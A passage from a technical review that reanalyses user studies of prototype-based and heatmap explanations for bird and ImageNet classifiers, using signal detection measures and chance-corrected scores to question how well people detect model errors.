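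Explanations can make errors seem more correct, as Kim and colleagues suspected, but here the effect was small. Most people can read digits without help, so they could see that the answers were wrong. With birds, the effect might be larger if participants can't identify the species themselves, or smaller if ten patches of plumage are less persuasive than three whole digits.

### How the share of errors changes the result

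Ford and colleagues also varied how many of the answers were wrong. People rated wrong answers more favorably when there were more of them, even though their trust in the system as a whole fell. The average rating of wrong answers rose from 1.23 when 3 percent of the answers were wrong to 1.93 at 30 percent and 1.99 at 60 percent. The second experiment, with 4 to 28 percent errors, showed a similar but smaller rise. At the lowest level, each person saw only one error among 30 answers. A single error may stand out more, but the rating at that level may also depend heavily on which errors people happened to see.

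If the same thing happens with birds, people may find each error more acceptable in a test where half of the predictions are wrong than they would in normal use. But researchers have a good reason to include so many errors, because at ProtoPNet's normal accuracy, ten photographs would contain only about two, which is too few to measure how often people accept them.

The share of errors also changes what a given pair of acceptance rates is worth. Suppose people judged 1,000 ordinary ProtoPNet predictions exactly as they did in HIVE:

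| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 799 right predictions | 585 | 214 |
| 201 wrong predictions | 108 | 93 |

They would judge 678 of the predictions correctly, fewer than the 799 they would get right by accepting every prediction. About 84 percent of the predictions they accepted would be right, slightly more than the 80 percent for all predictions. About 70 percent of the predictions they rejected would also be right, so a judgment of "incorrect" would be a poor reason to discard the model's answer, though it could be a reason to check it.

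A researcher who only wants to know whether people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones should tell them that half of the predictions are wrong. People then don't have to guess the model's accuracy, and any remaining lean toward one answer is easier to interpret. To find out how people would behave in normal use, the researcher could tell different groups that the model is right 50, 80 or 95 percent of the time and show all of them the same photographs. If the lean comes from people's expectations about accuracy, $c$ should become more negative as the stated accuracy rises, while $d'$ stays about the same.

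### InfoDisent and EPIC

Two later studies used the agreement task with newer methods. *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024) replaces the last stage of a trained network with one that separates the features more cleanly. Each feature then serves as a prototype, shown as the five training images that activate it most. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) does something similar without changing the network's predictions. Both studies recruited 60 people per dataset on Clickworker and asked each person 20 questions about images from either CUB or ImageNet.

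The table gives the acceptance rates from all three studies, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from them.

| Method | Images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| InfoDisent | Birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.68 | −0.53 |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.39 | −0.06 |
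| EPIC | Birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 | −0.24 |

In three of the four new tests, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The exception was InfoDisent on ImageNet, where they spotted 55.3 percent of the errors but also rejected many right predictions. InfoDisent's users were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones on birds than on ImageNet, even though they accepted more errors on birds.

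EPIC's result for birds is the worst in the table, because people accepted 70.6 percent of the wrong predictions and only 61.1 percent of the right ones. With about 1,200 answers, this is unlikely to be chance, unless a few misleading photographs had a large influence. Borycki and colleagues emphasise that participants were significantly confident in the model's right predictions, but this doesn't show that they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. In the study by Struski and colleagues, participants accepted 57.3 percent of the wrong predictions for birds, while random guessing would accept 50 percent, so the paper's claim that participants were significantly less overconfident than random guessing can't be right for birds.

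Both papers also list results for ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM, which they copied from HIVE and marked with an asterisk. The agreement results for ProtoPNet in all three papers therefore come from the same 50 people. Copying the results also weakens the comparison between methods. HIVE's participants came from Mechanical Turk, used a different display and judged different photographs, so InfoDisent's small advantage over ProtoPNet could have many causes.

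The "±" figures in these tables are not comparable either. HIVE gives the standard deviation between participants. EPIC's figures, such as 0.611 ± 0.487, exactly match the standard deviation of individual answers scored 0 or 1. InfoDisent's figures for ImageNet are below 10 points, but each person answered at most 20 questions, split between right and wrong predictions, so chance alone would produce a larger spread between participants for at least one of the two. HIVE's figures are the ones to use for calculating confidence intervals or planning a new study.

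Both papers describe the images as randomly drawn from the test sets. If this means that nobody balanced right and wrong predictions, the bird questions contained far fewer errors than HIVE's did, and the values of $c$ were measured under different conditions.

### Displays that might reduce overtrust

One idea is to show people less explanation. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants were rather confident in the model's right predictions however much explanation they saw, but their confidence in its wrong predictions tended to increase with the amount of explanation. If this also holds for bird classifiers, adding prototypes could make people more confident in wrong predictions without making right ones more convincing.

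Another approach is to show exactly which patches the model compared. Nguyen and colleagues tested classifiers closely related to part-prototype networks, which compare a photograph with training images patch by patch. Users of the better one saw five training photographs with the matching patches marked. They rejected 53.5 percent of wrong predictions, compared with 41.2 percent for the group without explanations. They also accepted slightly fewer correct predictions, 86.0 percent compared with 89.9 percent.

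In signal detection terms, $c$ moved from about −0.75 to −0.50, while $d'$ rose only from about 1.05 to 1.17, so most of the improvement came from greater scepticism. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people lost confidence when they saw the model matching background or uninformative patches. That would be a sensible reaction, but it also makes people reject correct predictions if the model uses the background for those too. Each group judged a different classifier's predictions, so the small difference in $d'$ may be due to the photographs.

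The most direct way to fix a display that shows only the predicted class is to show other likely classes too. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared two displays of five training photographs. The first took all five from the predicted species, and the second took one from each of the five species that the model ranked most likely. Each participant judged 30 predictions, drawn from equally large pools of correct and incorrect ones.

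| Photographs shown | Participants | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 33 | 91.0% | 22.3% |
| Five likeliest species | 27 | 79.8% | 49.3% |

Here people became more sceptical ($c$ moved from about −1.05 to −0.43) and better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones ($d'$ rose from about 0.58 to 0.82). Seeing the alternatives probably helped because many species seem a convincing match until one sees a closer match.

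Even so, the new display would not suit every use. The classifier was right 88.6 percent of the time on the full test set. If people judged 1,000 ordinary predictions the same way, they would catch about 31 more errors with the new display but also reject about 99 more correct predictions. Their accuracy would fall from about 83 to 76 percent. That might be acceptable if an error is dangerous and checking again takes little effort, but not for tasks where errors matter little, such as sorting holiday photographs.

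The study used whole photographs, but the idea is easy to apply to prototypes. In the tanager example, a display with the best matches from the runner-up class would include the black wing, which HIVE's display leaves out. A participant could then see how well the wing fits the photograph. To keep the comparison fair, both displays should contain the same number of patches.

Letting people question the explanation may also help. The evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which identify named features, such as breast colour, and then use them to choose a class. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people used such a model to distinguish two species of sparrow. With an interactive version, their accuracy improved mainly on photographs that the model got wrong, where it reached 65 percent. Where the model was right, their accuracy rose from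 89 to 91 percent. This is a better result than in the two studies of training photographs, because people caught more errors without rejecting more right answers.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a similar benefit for experts, but with a measure that can mislead. Experts who didn't correct the model's concepts agreed with 81 percent of its predictions, 11 points more than its accuracy, which the study takes as a sign of overtrust. Those who did correct them agreed with 66 percent of its initial predictions, 4 points less than its accuracy. But comparing agreement with accuracy doesn't show whether the experts agreed with the correct predictions. Someone who accepts 70 percent of predictions at random matches the accuracy of a model that is right 70 percent of the time, but still accepts 70 percent of its errors.

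An interactive prototype display could let people cross out a match they don't believe and see the totals change. In the tanager example, a careful participant would cross out the crest, because the bird has none. The total for cardinal would drop from 4.65 to 3.04, still ahead of the tanager's 2.40, and the probability of "cardinal" would fall from about 90 to 65 percent. The network would still give the wrong answer, but the participant would know it was no longer a confident one.

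## Asking people to choose the right class among rivals

In the agreement task, a person who is easily convinced can accept every prediction. The distinction task prevents this by having participants choose one of several rival classes. Kim and colleagues made the distinction task HIVE's main test, partly because they expected less confirmation bias when people have to compare several explanations.

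In terms of signal detection theory, the threshold for saying "correct" no longer matters. A generous participant may find all four explanations convincing but still has to pick the most convincing one, and generosity makes all four seem more convincing by the same amount. Other biases remain, such as a preference for the class whose source photographs show a bird in the same pose or against the same sky. Participants also know that one of the options is right, which someone using a classifier normally doesn't know.

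### HIVE's results with four options

With ProtoPNet, participants saw explanations for the four classes the model ranked as most likely. They chose the right one 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With ProtoTree, the score was 33.8 percent. Both scores are significantly better than chance.

ProtoTree's score looks even weaker when we consider that people had to decide correctly at both of the last two forks. If the two decisions were equally hard and independent, people got each one right with probability

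$$\sqrt{0.338}\approx 0.58$$

People did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance when deciding whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

Neither score shows whether prototypes help people catch errors, because Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the models had classified correctly. On these photographs, the right class always has the highest total, so a participant can score 100 percent either by reproducing the model's reasoning perfectly or by recognising the birds. According to *Supplementary material for "HIVE"*, Kim and colleagues also cut the ProtoPNet task to four photographs per person because its explanations were so complex.

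These two participants would give different answers only if the model was wrong. In the tanager example, someone who follows the model would choose the cardinal because its prototypes match best overall, while someone who notices that the bird has no crest might choose the tanager. HIVE's prototype studies left out every photograph that the model got wrong.

Kim and colleagues did include wrong predictions when they tested heatmaps. For those photographs, they showed participants the model's three most likely classes and the true class. Participants were less accurate than on correct predictions, and with Grad-CAM their accuracy fell almost to chance. We don't know whether ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent would also have fallen that far on wrong predictions.

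There is some reason to expect a drop. The wrong options in the ProtoPNet task were classes the model had ranked lower, so their prototypes matched the photograph less well by the model's measure. When the model makes an error, the wrong class is the one that matches best by that measure. This makes it harder to spot than the rivals in HIVE's task, at least for people who judge similarity much as the model does.

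### From four options to two

Later studies mostly show two classes instead of four and ask which one the model predicted. Strictly speaking, this is an output prediction task in the form of a distinction task.

*This Looks Like Those* (2023) introduced this version to test ProtoConcepts, a modification that lets a part-prototype network illustrate each prototype with several training patches. A normal prototype is a single point in the network's feature space. ProtoConcepts replaces the point with a ball, and every training patch inside the ball illustrates the prototype. The network gives all these patches the same similarity score, so they all represent the prototype equally well.

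Showing several patches for a prototype can correct a misleading impression given by a single patch. For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed a patch with a red throat, which suggests that the network responded to that colour. ProtoConcepts showed some patches with red throats and others with grey ones, which suggests that its prototype represented the grey head and its transition to the body.

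The study used ten random test photographs and the model's top two predicted classes for each. After the researchers removed one nonsensical response per survey, 49 people remained for each method. They chose correctly 62.1 percent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 percent with ProtoPNet. Guessing would score 50 percent. The difference between the methods is significant (p = 0.003), but ProtoPNet's score is not significantly better than guessing.

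The reason ProtoConcepts did better is less clear. Showing several patches per prototype may have made the feature clearer, as intended, but it also gave people more pictures of each species. To test this, a study could show a comparison group ProtoPNet's prototypes with the same number of extra patches, chosen at random from the same species. If that group also scored 62 percent, the extra pictures would explain the improvement.

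It is also unclear whether participants had to choose the class the model predicted, as the description of the study says, or "the correct class", as the caption to the example questions says. The difference matters for random test photographs, because the model gets about one in five of them wrong. Suppose someone picks the true species 70 percent of the time, and the true species is always the other option when the model is wrong. If the researchers count the model's prediction as the right answer, this person scores only $0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.3=0.62$.

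In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using only bird photographs that both of their models had classified correctly. Their network, also called LucidPPN, has one branch that receives a grey version of the image and another that receives only its colours, so the display can show whether a bird's head matches in shape and texture but not in colour. The network also learns its prototypes in the same order for every class. For example, the first is always a head and the second always a belly.

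Thirty people answered ten questions about LucidPPN, and another thirty answered ten about PIP-Net. They chose the right class 67.9 percent of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0 percent with PIP-Net. The evidence for a real difference is weak. Pach and colleagues report p = 0.044 from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that LucidPPN is better. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. With two groups of 30, a study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is about 13 points or more.

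The displays differed in more than their treatment of colour. LucidPPN's always showed four parts per class, while PIP-Net's showed one to four, with an average of about three. LucidPPN's also showed the parts in matching order, which suits this task because people can compare head with head and belly with belly. This helps someone choosing between two species, but it would help less with a single prediction.

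LucidPPN's best published accuracy on birds is 81.5 percent, which Pach and colleagues report for a network with 12 parts per class. People judged a network with four, so no single version has been shown to have both that accuracy and the clarity found in the study.

The InfoDisent and EPIC studies also used the two-choice task, again with 60 people per set of images and 20 questions each. In both studies, people had to say which of the two most likely classes the model had predicted for random test photographs. They scored 64.7 percent on birds and 59.3 percent on ImageNet with InfoDisent, and 55.0 and 56.8 percent with EPIC.

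ProDG, which uses generated prototype images, has the highest two-choice score so far. In May 2026, Borycki and colleagues reported that people chose correctly 73 percent of the time on ImageNet. They found lower accuracy on birds, which they attribute to the species being similar.

However, ProDG's participants had an easier choice. They compared two explanations and chose the one that better matched a photograph. ProDG generated the images in one explanation starting from the names of the most strongly activated classes, and those in the other starting from the names of randomly selected classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random one may have nothing in common with the photograph. If the photograph shows a snake, people can probably reject pictures of toasters without understanding much about the classifier.

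### Correcting for chance

A score of 54.5 percent means more with four options than with two. The usual correction subtracts the score expected from guessing and divides by the room left above it. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $k$ the number of options, the corrected score is

$$q=\frac{p-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

$q$ is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. We can read $q$ as the share of questions people knew the answer to, assuming they guessed at random on the rest. For ProtoPNet in HIVE, $q$ is about 0.39. Someone who knows 39 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 61 will get about 15 of those right, for a total of about 54.

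| Method | Images | Classes to choose from | People | Correct | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (HIVE) | Birds | Four likeliest | 50 | 54.5% | 39% |
| ProtoTree (HIVE) | Birds | Four at the end of the path | 50 | 33.8% | 12% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | Two likeliest | 49 | 51.5% | 3% |
| ProtoConcepts | Birds | Two likeliest | 49 | 62.1% | 24% |
| PIP-Net | Birds | Two likeliest | 30 | 60.0% | 20% |
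| LucidPPN | Birds | Two likeliest | 30 | 67.9% | 36% |
| InfoDisent | Birds | Two likeliest | 60 | 64.7% | 29% |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | Two likeliest | 60 | 59.3% | 19% |
| EPIC | Birds | Two likeliest | 60 | 55.0% | 10% |
| EPIC | ImageNet | Two likeliest | 60 | 56.8% | 14% |
| ProDG | ImageNet | Likeliest against random | Not stated | 73% | 46% |

The correction changes the order considerably. ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent in HIVE is lower than LucidPPN's 67.9 percent, but its corrected score is slightly higher. This doesn't show that ProtoPNet's explanations are better, because ProtoPNet gets 39 percent in one row and 3 percent in another.

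### How ProtoPNet can score both 39 and 3 percent

Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. The 95 percent margins of error on the corrected scores are about 11 points for HIVE and 10 for the two-choice study, so the intervals don't overlap.

The most likely cause is the difficulty of the rivals. Suppose people can always rule out the third and fourth most likely classes but can't tell the top two apart. With four options, they rule out two and guess between the other two, scoring 50 percent, or 33 percent after correction. With only the top two, they also score 50 percent, but the corrected score is 0. Their ability is the same in both tasks, but the corrected scores differ because only the four-option task includes easy rivals to rule out.

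The uncorrected scores fit this account well. Anyone who picks the right class out of four must have preferred it to the runner-up, so if people judge each explanation independently of the others, they should do at least as well when the runner-up is the only rival. HIVE's participants should then score at least 54.5 percent, and the 51.5 percent in the other study is within the margin of error of that figure.

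Under the bell-curve model from signal detection theory, if all rivals are equally hard, people who score 54.5 percent when choosing among the right class and three rivals should score about 76 percent when choosing between the right class and one rival. A four-choice score of 54.5 percent is thus compatible with two-choice scores from about 55 to 76 percent, depending on how much harder the runner-up is than the other rivals.

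The choice of photographs probably contributed too. HIVE used only photographs the model had classified correctly, while the 2023 study drew ten at random. A random sample includes errors and narrow decisions, where the top two classes are likely to be hard to tell apart. The two studies also used different trained versions of ProtoPNet and showed the prototypes differently.

A researcher could separate these causes by showing the same photographs to three groups. One group would choose among the top four classes, another between the top two, and the third between the first and fourth. If the third group did much better than the second, the difficulty of the rivals would matter more than the number of options.

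### Why the scores don't make a league table

The papers on InfoDisent, EPIC and ProDG list their scores beside figures mostly copied from earlier papers, so readers may rank methods that were tested differently. On ImageNet, ProDG scored 73 percent, compared with 57 percent for EPIC and 59 percent for InfoDisent, but the rival was a random class in ProDG's study and the runner-up class in the other two.

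The participants also differed between studies. ProtoConcepts recruited people on Mechanical Turk, while LucidPPN, InfoDisent and EPIC paid people on Clickworker. ProDG used unpaid participants, who filled in a Google Forms questionnaire with three ImageNet photographs. It doesn't state how many people took part, but its p-value of 0.00003 would fit roughly 60 to 80 answers from 20 to 27 people. ProDG's score, the highest in the table, would then also be the least certain, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

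The "±" figures are misleading because they measure three different things:

| Method | Published figure | What the "±" measures | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1 ± 5.4 | Margin of error on the average | 5 points |
| LucidPPN | 67.9 ± 16.9 | Spread between participants | 6 points |
| ProDG | 0.73 ± 0.44 | Spread of single answers | 10 points |

*This Looks Like Those* describes its figure of 5.4 points as 1.96 standard deviations. This can't refer to the spread between participants, because their standard deviation would then be only 2.8 points, while chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points when each person answers ten questions. If 5.4 is instead the margin of error on the average, the usual formulas closely reproduce the published p-values.

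For ProDG, as for EPIC, the "±" figure adds nothing to the score, because it follows directly from the average:

$$\sqrt{0.73\times 0.27}\approx 0.44$$

EPIC's result on birds was 0.55 ± 0.497, and the 0.497 would be the same with 30 answers or 30,000. A reader who took every "±" figure for a margin of error would think this result was about nine times as uncertain as ProtoConcepts' result, although the EPIC study had more participants and asked each of them more questions.

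Borycki and colleagues also compared ProDG, InfoDisent and EPIC more directly, by showing participants all three explanations for the same image and asking them to choose the best. The average ranks were 1.85, 1.95 and 2.20, where 1 is best. ProDG's lead over InfoDisent looks much weaker here than in the table of scores. The researchers call this gap of 0.10 significant, but their test would need about 1,000 comparisons to detect a gap that small, far more than the study seems to have had. The ranks also show which explanation people preferred, which may not be the one that helped them most.

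In all the two-choice studies, researchers tested a method they had developed. They also chose the rivals, the number of patches and the layout, any of which can favour a method unintentionally. The ProtoConcepts study is a partial exception, because two of its authors, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin, had also helped to create ProtoPNet, the method that did worse. Developers do publish unflattering results, such as EPIC's low score on birds. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had developed none of the four methods they tested.

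A fair comparison would rerun the older methods, give each method the same photographs, pair of classes and number of patches, and assign participants at random. If scores vary between people as much as they did in the LucidPPN study, detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 50 people per method. Half of the photographs should be ones the model got wrong, with the predicted class and the true class as the two options. For these, the researcher should ask which class the model predicted and which class is correct. Someone who answers both correctly has recognized the model's prediction and its error. No distinction study of prototypes has yet tested whether people can do this.

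## Comparing prototypes with heatmaps and with whole example images

A part-prototype explanation takes a long time to read and needs a special kind of network. A heatmap or a few training photographs can accompany almost any image classifier, so prototypes are worth the extra effort only if they help people more than these simpler explanations do.

### What a fair comparison needs

Every group should do the same task with the same photographs, and the classifiers should be equally accurate. Otherwise one group may get errors that are easier to spot. The groups should also spend a similar amount of time reading, or the researcher should report the times beside the scores.

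HIVE only partly meets these conditions. The average study took 13.6 minutes with ProtoPNet, 6.9 with Grad-CAM and 6.6 with BagNet. On birds, the network behind Grad-CAM (81.0 percent accuracy) and ProtoPNet (79.9 percent) were close enough, but BagNet's accuracy was only 74.2 percent. Each method also explained a different network with its own errors, so the groups couldn't all judge the same wrong predictions.

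A researcher could avoid most of these problems by explaining the same network in different ways. For example, one group could see the prototypes for a ProtoPNet prediction while another sees a Grad-CAM heatmap for the same prediction.

### Why the two heatmaps changed places

In HIVE's agreement task with birds, participants accepted 72.4 percent of right predictions and 67.2 percent of wrong ones with Grad-CAM, compared with 75.6 and 57.6 percent with BagNet. BagNet's $d'$, which measures how well people tell right predictions from wrong ones, was therefore about as high as ProtoPNet's 0.53, while Grad-CAM's was close to ProtoTree's 0.09.

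In the distinction task, the two heatmap methods ranked in the opposite order, at least on photographs that the network had classified correctly. On those photographs, Grad-CAM also scored well above ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent.

| Heatmap | Images | $d'$ in the agreement task | Right class chosen when the network was right | Right class chosen when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 0.15 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
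| BagNet | Birds | 0.50 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 0.42 | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 0.04 | 38.4% | 26.0% |

Grad-CAM's lead of 26 points on correctly classified birds is far too large to be due to chance. BagNet's lead in the agreement task is less certain (p is about 0.07 if people's acceptance of right and wrong predictions varied independently). On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better in the agreement task as well.

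Grad-CAM's high score most likely came from the way Kim and colleagues coloured the heatmaps. According to *Supplementary material for "HIVE"*, they scaled each heatmap separately in the agreement task, so weak evidence looked as vivid as strong evidence. In the distinction task, they scaled the four heatmaps for a photograph together, which preserved the differences in strength.

With Grad-CAM, these differences come close to revealing the answer. The network behind it, a ResNet-50, averages each feature over the $Z$ cells of its grid and then computes a weighted sum. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature $k$ in one cell and $w^c_k$ for its weight for class $c$. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the heatmap for class $c$ adds up to

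$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k\,\bar{A}^k$$

where $\bar{A}^k$ is the average of feature $k$. The right-hand side is the network's score for the class, apart from a constant. The class with the highest score will therefore tend to have the brightest heatmap, and someone who always picks the brightest will usually pick the network's prediction. This strategy works well when the network is right and fails when it is wrong, as Grad-CAM's scores did.

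Participants' other answers fit this account. Kim and colleagues asked participants which class the network had predicted. Those using Grad-CAM on birds answered correctly 69.2 percent of the time when the network was right and 53.6 percent when it was wrong. The values in BagNet's heatmaps also add up to the class score, but people had trouble judging those totals by eye.

Participants may also have chosen the heatmap that fitted the bird best. When the network classified a test image correctly, the heatmap's brightest point fell on the bird 92 percent of the time for the predicted class and 74 percent for the runner-up. When the network was wrong, the figures were 83 percent for the predicted class and 73 percent for the true one, so this strategy would also favour the network's answer. However, Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between such measures and participants'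 choices, which makes brightness the better explanation. Repeating the distinction task with separately scaled heatmaps could test this.

The two tasks also require different information from a heatmap. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a dog's fur. This may help explain why the dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but not why it is a dog rather than a cat. Likewise, a heatmap that helps distinguish four similar species may help little in deciding whether a single prediction is right.

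Grad-CAM's 71.2 percent is therefore poor evidence that heatmaps help people more than prototypes. Grad-CAM users could see roughly how strongly the network favoured each class, while Kim and colleagues had removed the similarity scores from ProtoPNet's display. Prototypes shown with their scores might have done just as well, because the scores would also have indicated how strongly the network favoured each class.

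### Adding photographs to the heatmaps

ProtoPNet's display had an advantage because it included the photographs that the prototypes came from. To make up for this, Kim and colleagues ran a second version of the agreement task in which participants saw three photographs of the predicted class beside the heatmap.

| Display | Images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | $d'$ |
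|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM with photographs | Birds | 83.2% | 63.2% | 0.62 |
| BagNet with photographs | Birds | 83.6% | 55.6% | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM with photographs | ImageNet | 78.4% | 56.4% | 0.62 |
| BagNet with photographs | ImageNet | 77.2% | 57.2% | 0.56 |

With Grad-CAM on birds, people became much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones with the photographs ($d'$ rose from 0.15 to 0.62). They also became more willing to accept predictions in general ($c$ moved from about −0.52 to −0.65), which cancelled most of the benefit where the network was wrong. As a result, acceptance of right predictions rose from 72.4 to 83.2 percent, but detection of wrong ones rose only from 32.8 to 36.8 percent.

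On birds, people had a higher $d'$ with either kind of heatmap and photographs than with ProtoPNet. The differences are small enough to be chance, since average accuracy was 60.0 percent with Grad-CAM, 64.0 percent with BagNet and 59.8 percent with ProtoPNet. But HIVE found no sign that people learned more from ten prototypes than from a heatmap and three ordinary photographs, which they could read much faster.

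We can't tell how much the heatmaps contributed to these scores, because no group saw the photographs alone.

### Nearest photographs against heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) came much closer to a fair comparison in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They used a single classifier and took the images for every group from the same set. Participants saw a photograph, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw either a heatmap or the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the new one. Each group had 30 to 35 people, recruited on Prolific.

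One of the heatmaps served as a placebo because it came from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using any information about the classifier. The table gives the results for unaltered images, both of ImageNet's varied objects and of 120 dog breeds.

| Display | Objects: right accepted | Objects: wrong accepted | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
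| Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Placebo heatmap | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Nearest photographs | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

The nearest photographs worked best on everyday objects. When Nguyen and colleagues included images altered to fool the classifier, people were right 76.1 percent of the time with the photographs and 72.6 percent with Grad-CAM, a significant difference. Grad-CAM did not do significantly better than the placebo heatmap, so its information about the classifier had little measurable value.

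On dogs, the photographs lowered accuracy over all images from 61.7 percent with only the confidence score to 57.2 percent, again a significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the nearest photographs often show a breed that looks almost identical to the true one, which makes a wrong prediction look convincing. Bird species pose the same problem, and patches might make it worse, since two breeds or species can look alike in a patch even when the whole animals differ.

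Before each question, every group also saw three typical photographs of the predicted class. The study therefore measured how much the nearest photographs help people who have already seen typical ones, and it may underestimate how much examples help people who would otherwise see none.

The photographs' poor result on dogs also depends on the mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues chose equal numbers of easy, medium and hard cases, but in the full dog collection the classifier gets about 71 percent of images right with high confidence. People shown the nearest photographs accepted 97.5 percent of these predictions, compared with 86.7 percent for people shown only the confidence score. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered images by how common each kind is, people shown the nearest photographs reached 82.9 percent accuracy, the best result of any group and slightly better than the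 81.1 percent from automatically accepting every prediction with a confidence of at least 50 percent.

Later work also suggests including a confidence score in the comparison. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a confidence score was the only one of six explanations that substantially helped people judge an AI's decision, although Grad-CAM was among the best at making them trust it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments with tables and text in which similar examples improved people's overall performance and no other explanation did, including highlighting the important inputs.

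### What marking the patches adds

The 2022 study in which Nguyen and colleagues compared bird photographs patch by patch provides the best evidence on whether patches add anything to whole photographs. Besides the groups described earlier, they tested people who saw the same kind of explanation from the same classifier, but without the marks showing which patches it had matched. This separates the effect of the marks from the effect of the photographs.

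The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and the share of all predictions it accepted. With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, these two figures determine the separate acceptance rates. If $a$ is the accuracy and $r$ the share accepted, then

$$H=r+a-\tfrac12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F=r-a+\tfrac12$$

For photographs without marks, $a$ is 65.7 percent and $r$ is 76.9 percent, so people accepted 92.7 percent of correct predictions and 61.2 percent of wrong ones.

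| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five photographs | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| The same with matching patches marked | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

Marking the patches made people more sceptical of the classifier's predictions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose to 69.7 percent only because half of the predictions they saw were wrong, so being more sceptical helped. The classifier was right 83.3 percent of the time on the full test set. If people judged a sample of those predictions in the same way, marking the patches would lower their accuracy from about 84 to 81 percent.

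The study's second patch-matching classifier gave nearly the same result, with a $d'$ of 1.09 without marks and 1.04 with them. On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference to accuracy. These classifiers match patches between whole photographs and store no prototypes, so the result may not apply exactly to classifiers that do. It is still a good reason to include unmarked source photographs in a test of prototypes.

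The choice of photographs can matter more than the marks. In the 2023 study by Nguyen and colleagues, $d'$ rose when people saw the five most likely species instead of only the predicted one. A comparison between prototypes and photographs should therefore include a display with other likely species, because photographs of the predicted species alone are a weak baseline.

That paper misreports a figure from the 2022 study. It gives 81.5 percent as the share of wrong predictions that people accepted when they saw the nearest photographs, but that is the share of all predictions they accepted. They accepted 66.8 percent of the wrong ones.

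### Comparisons that leave out the prototypes

Two studies compare ProtoPNet with other methods directly, but neither shows participants its prototypes.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), Dawoud, Samek and colleagues had 76 people play a guessing game. Each round began with an almost black picture, and players had a minute to name the object in it. Every four seconds the game uncovered more of the picture, starting with the regions that an explanation method had marked as most important. The methods were ProtoPNet, occlusion (covering parts of an image to see how far the classifier's confidence drops) and layer-wise relevance propagation (tracing the classifier's score back to the pixels). For comparison, some rounds used maps of regions that people had chosen.

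| Source of the map | Rounds solved | Average number of pixels uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |
| Relevance propagation | 84% | 3,332 |
| People | 81% | 3,007 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |

ProtoPNet's first place means little, because players saw about 40 percent more of the image with it than with relevance propagation. Dawoud and colleagues let ProtoPNet's heatmap uncover up to a sixth of the image, but usually limited the other two methods to about a tenth. They also showed only the heatmap of ProtoPNet's best-matching prototype, because they considered the full explanation too complex to compare with the other methods. They recommend that future studies test the full explanation.

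The game mainly rewards maps that quickly uncover a recognisable object. If a classifier recognised airliners by the sky around them, an accurate map would score poorly because it would uncover the sky first.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey of 148 people about pictures of well-known animals. Respondents saw up to six explanations for a picture, without the names of the methods, and chose up to two as the best. ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE received 763, and RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, received 643. In a pilot study, people had been confused by how different the explanations looked, so the researchers redrew them all in the same style, with coloured outlines. This made the comparison fairer, but ProtoPNet's explanation then showed only a location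 in the picture.

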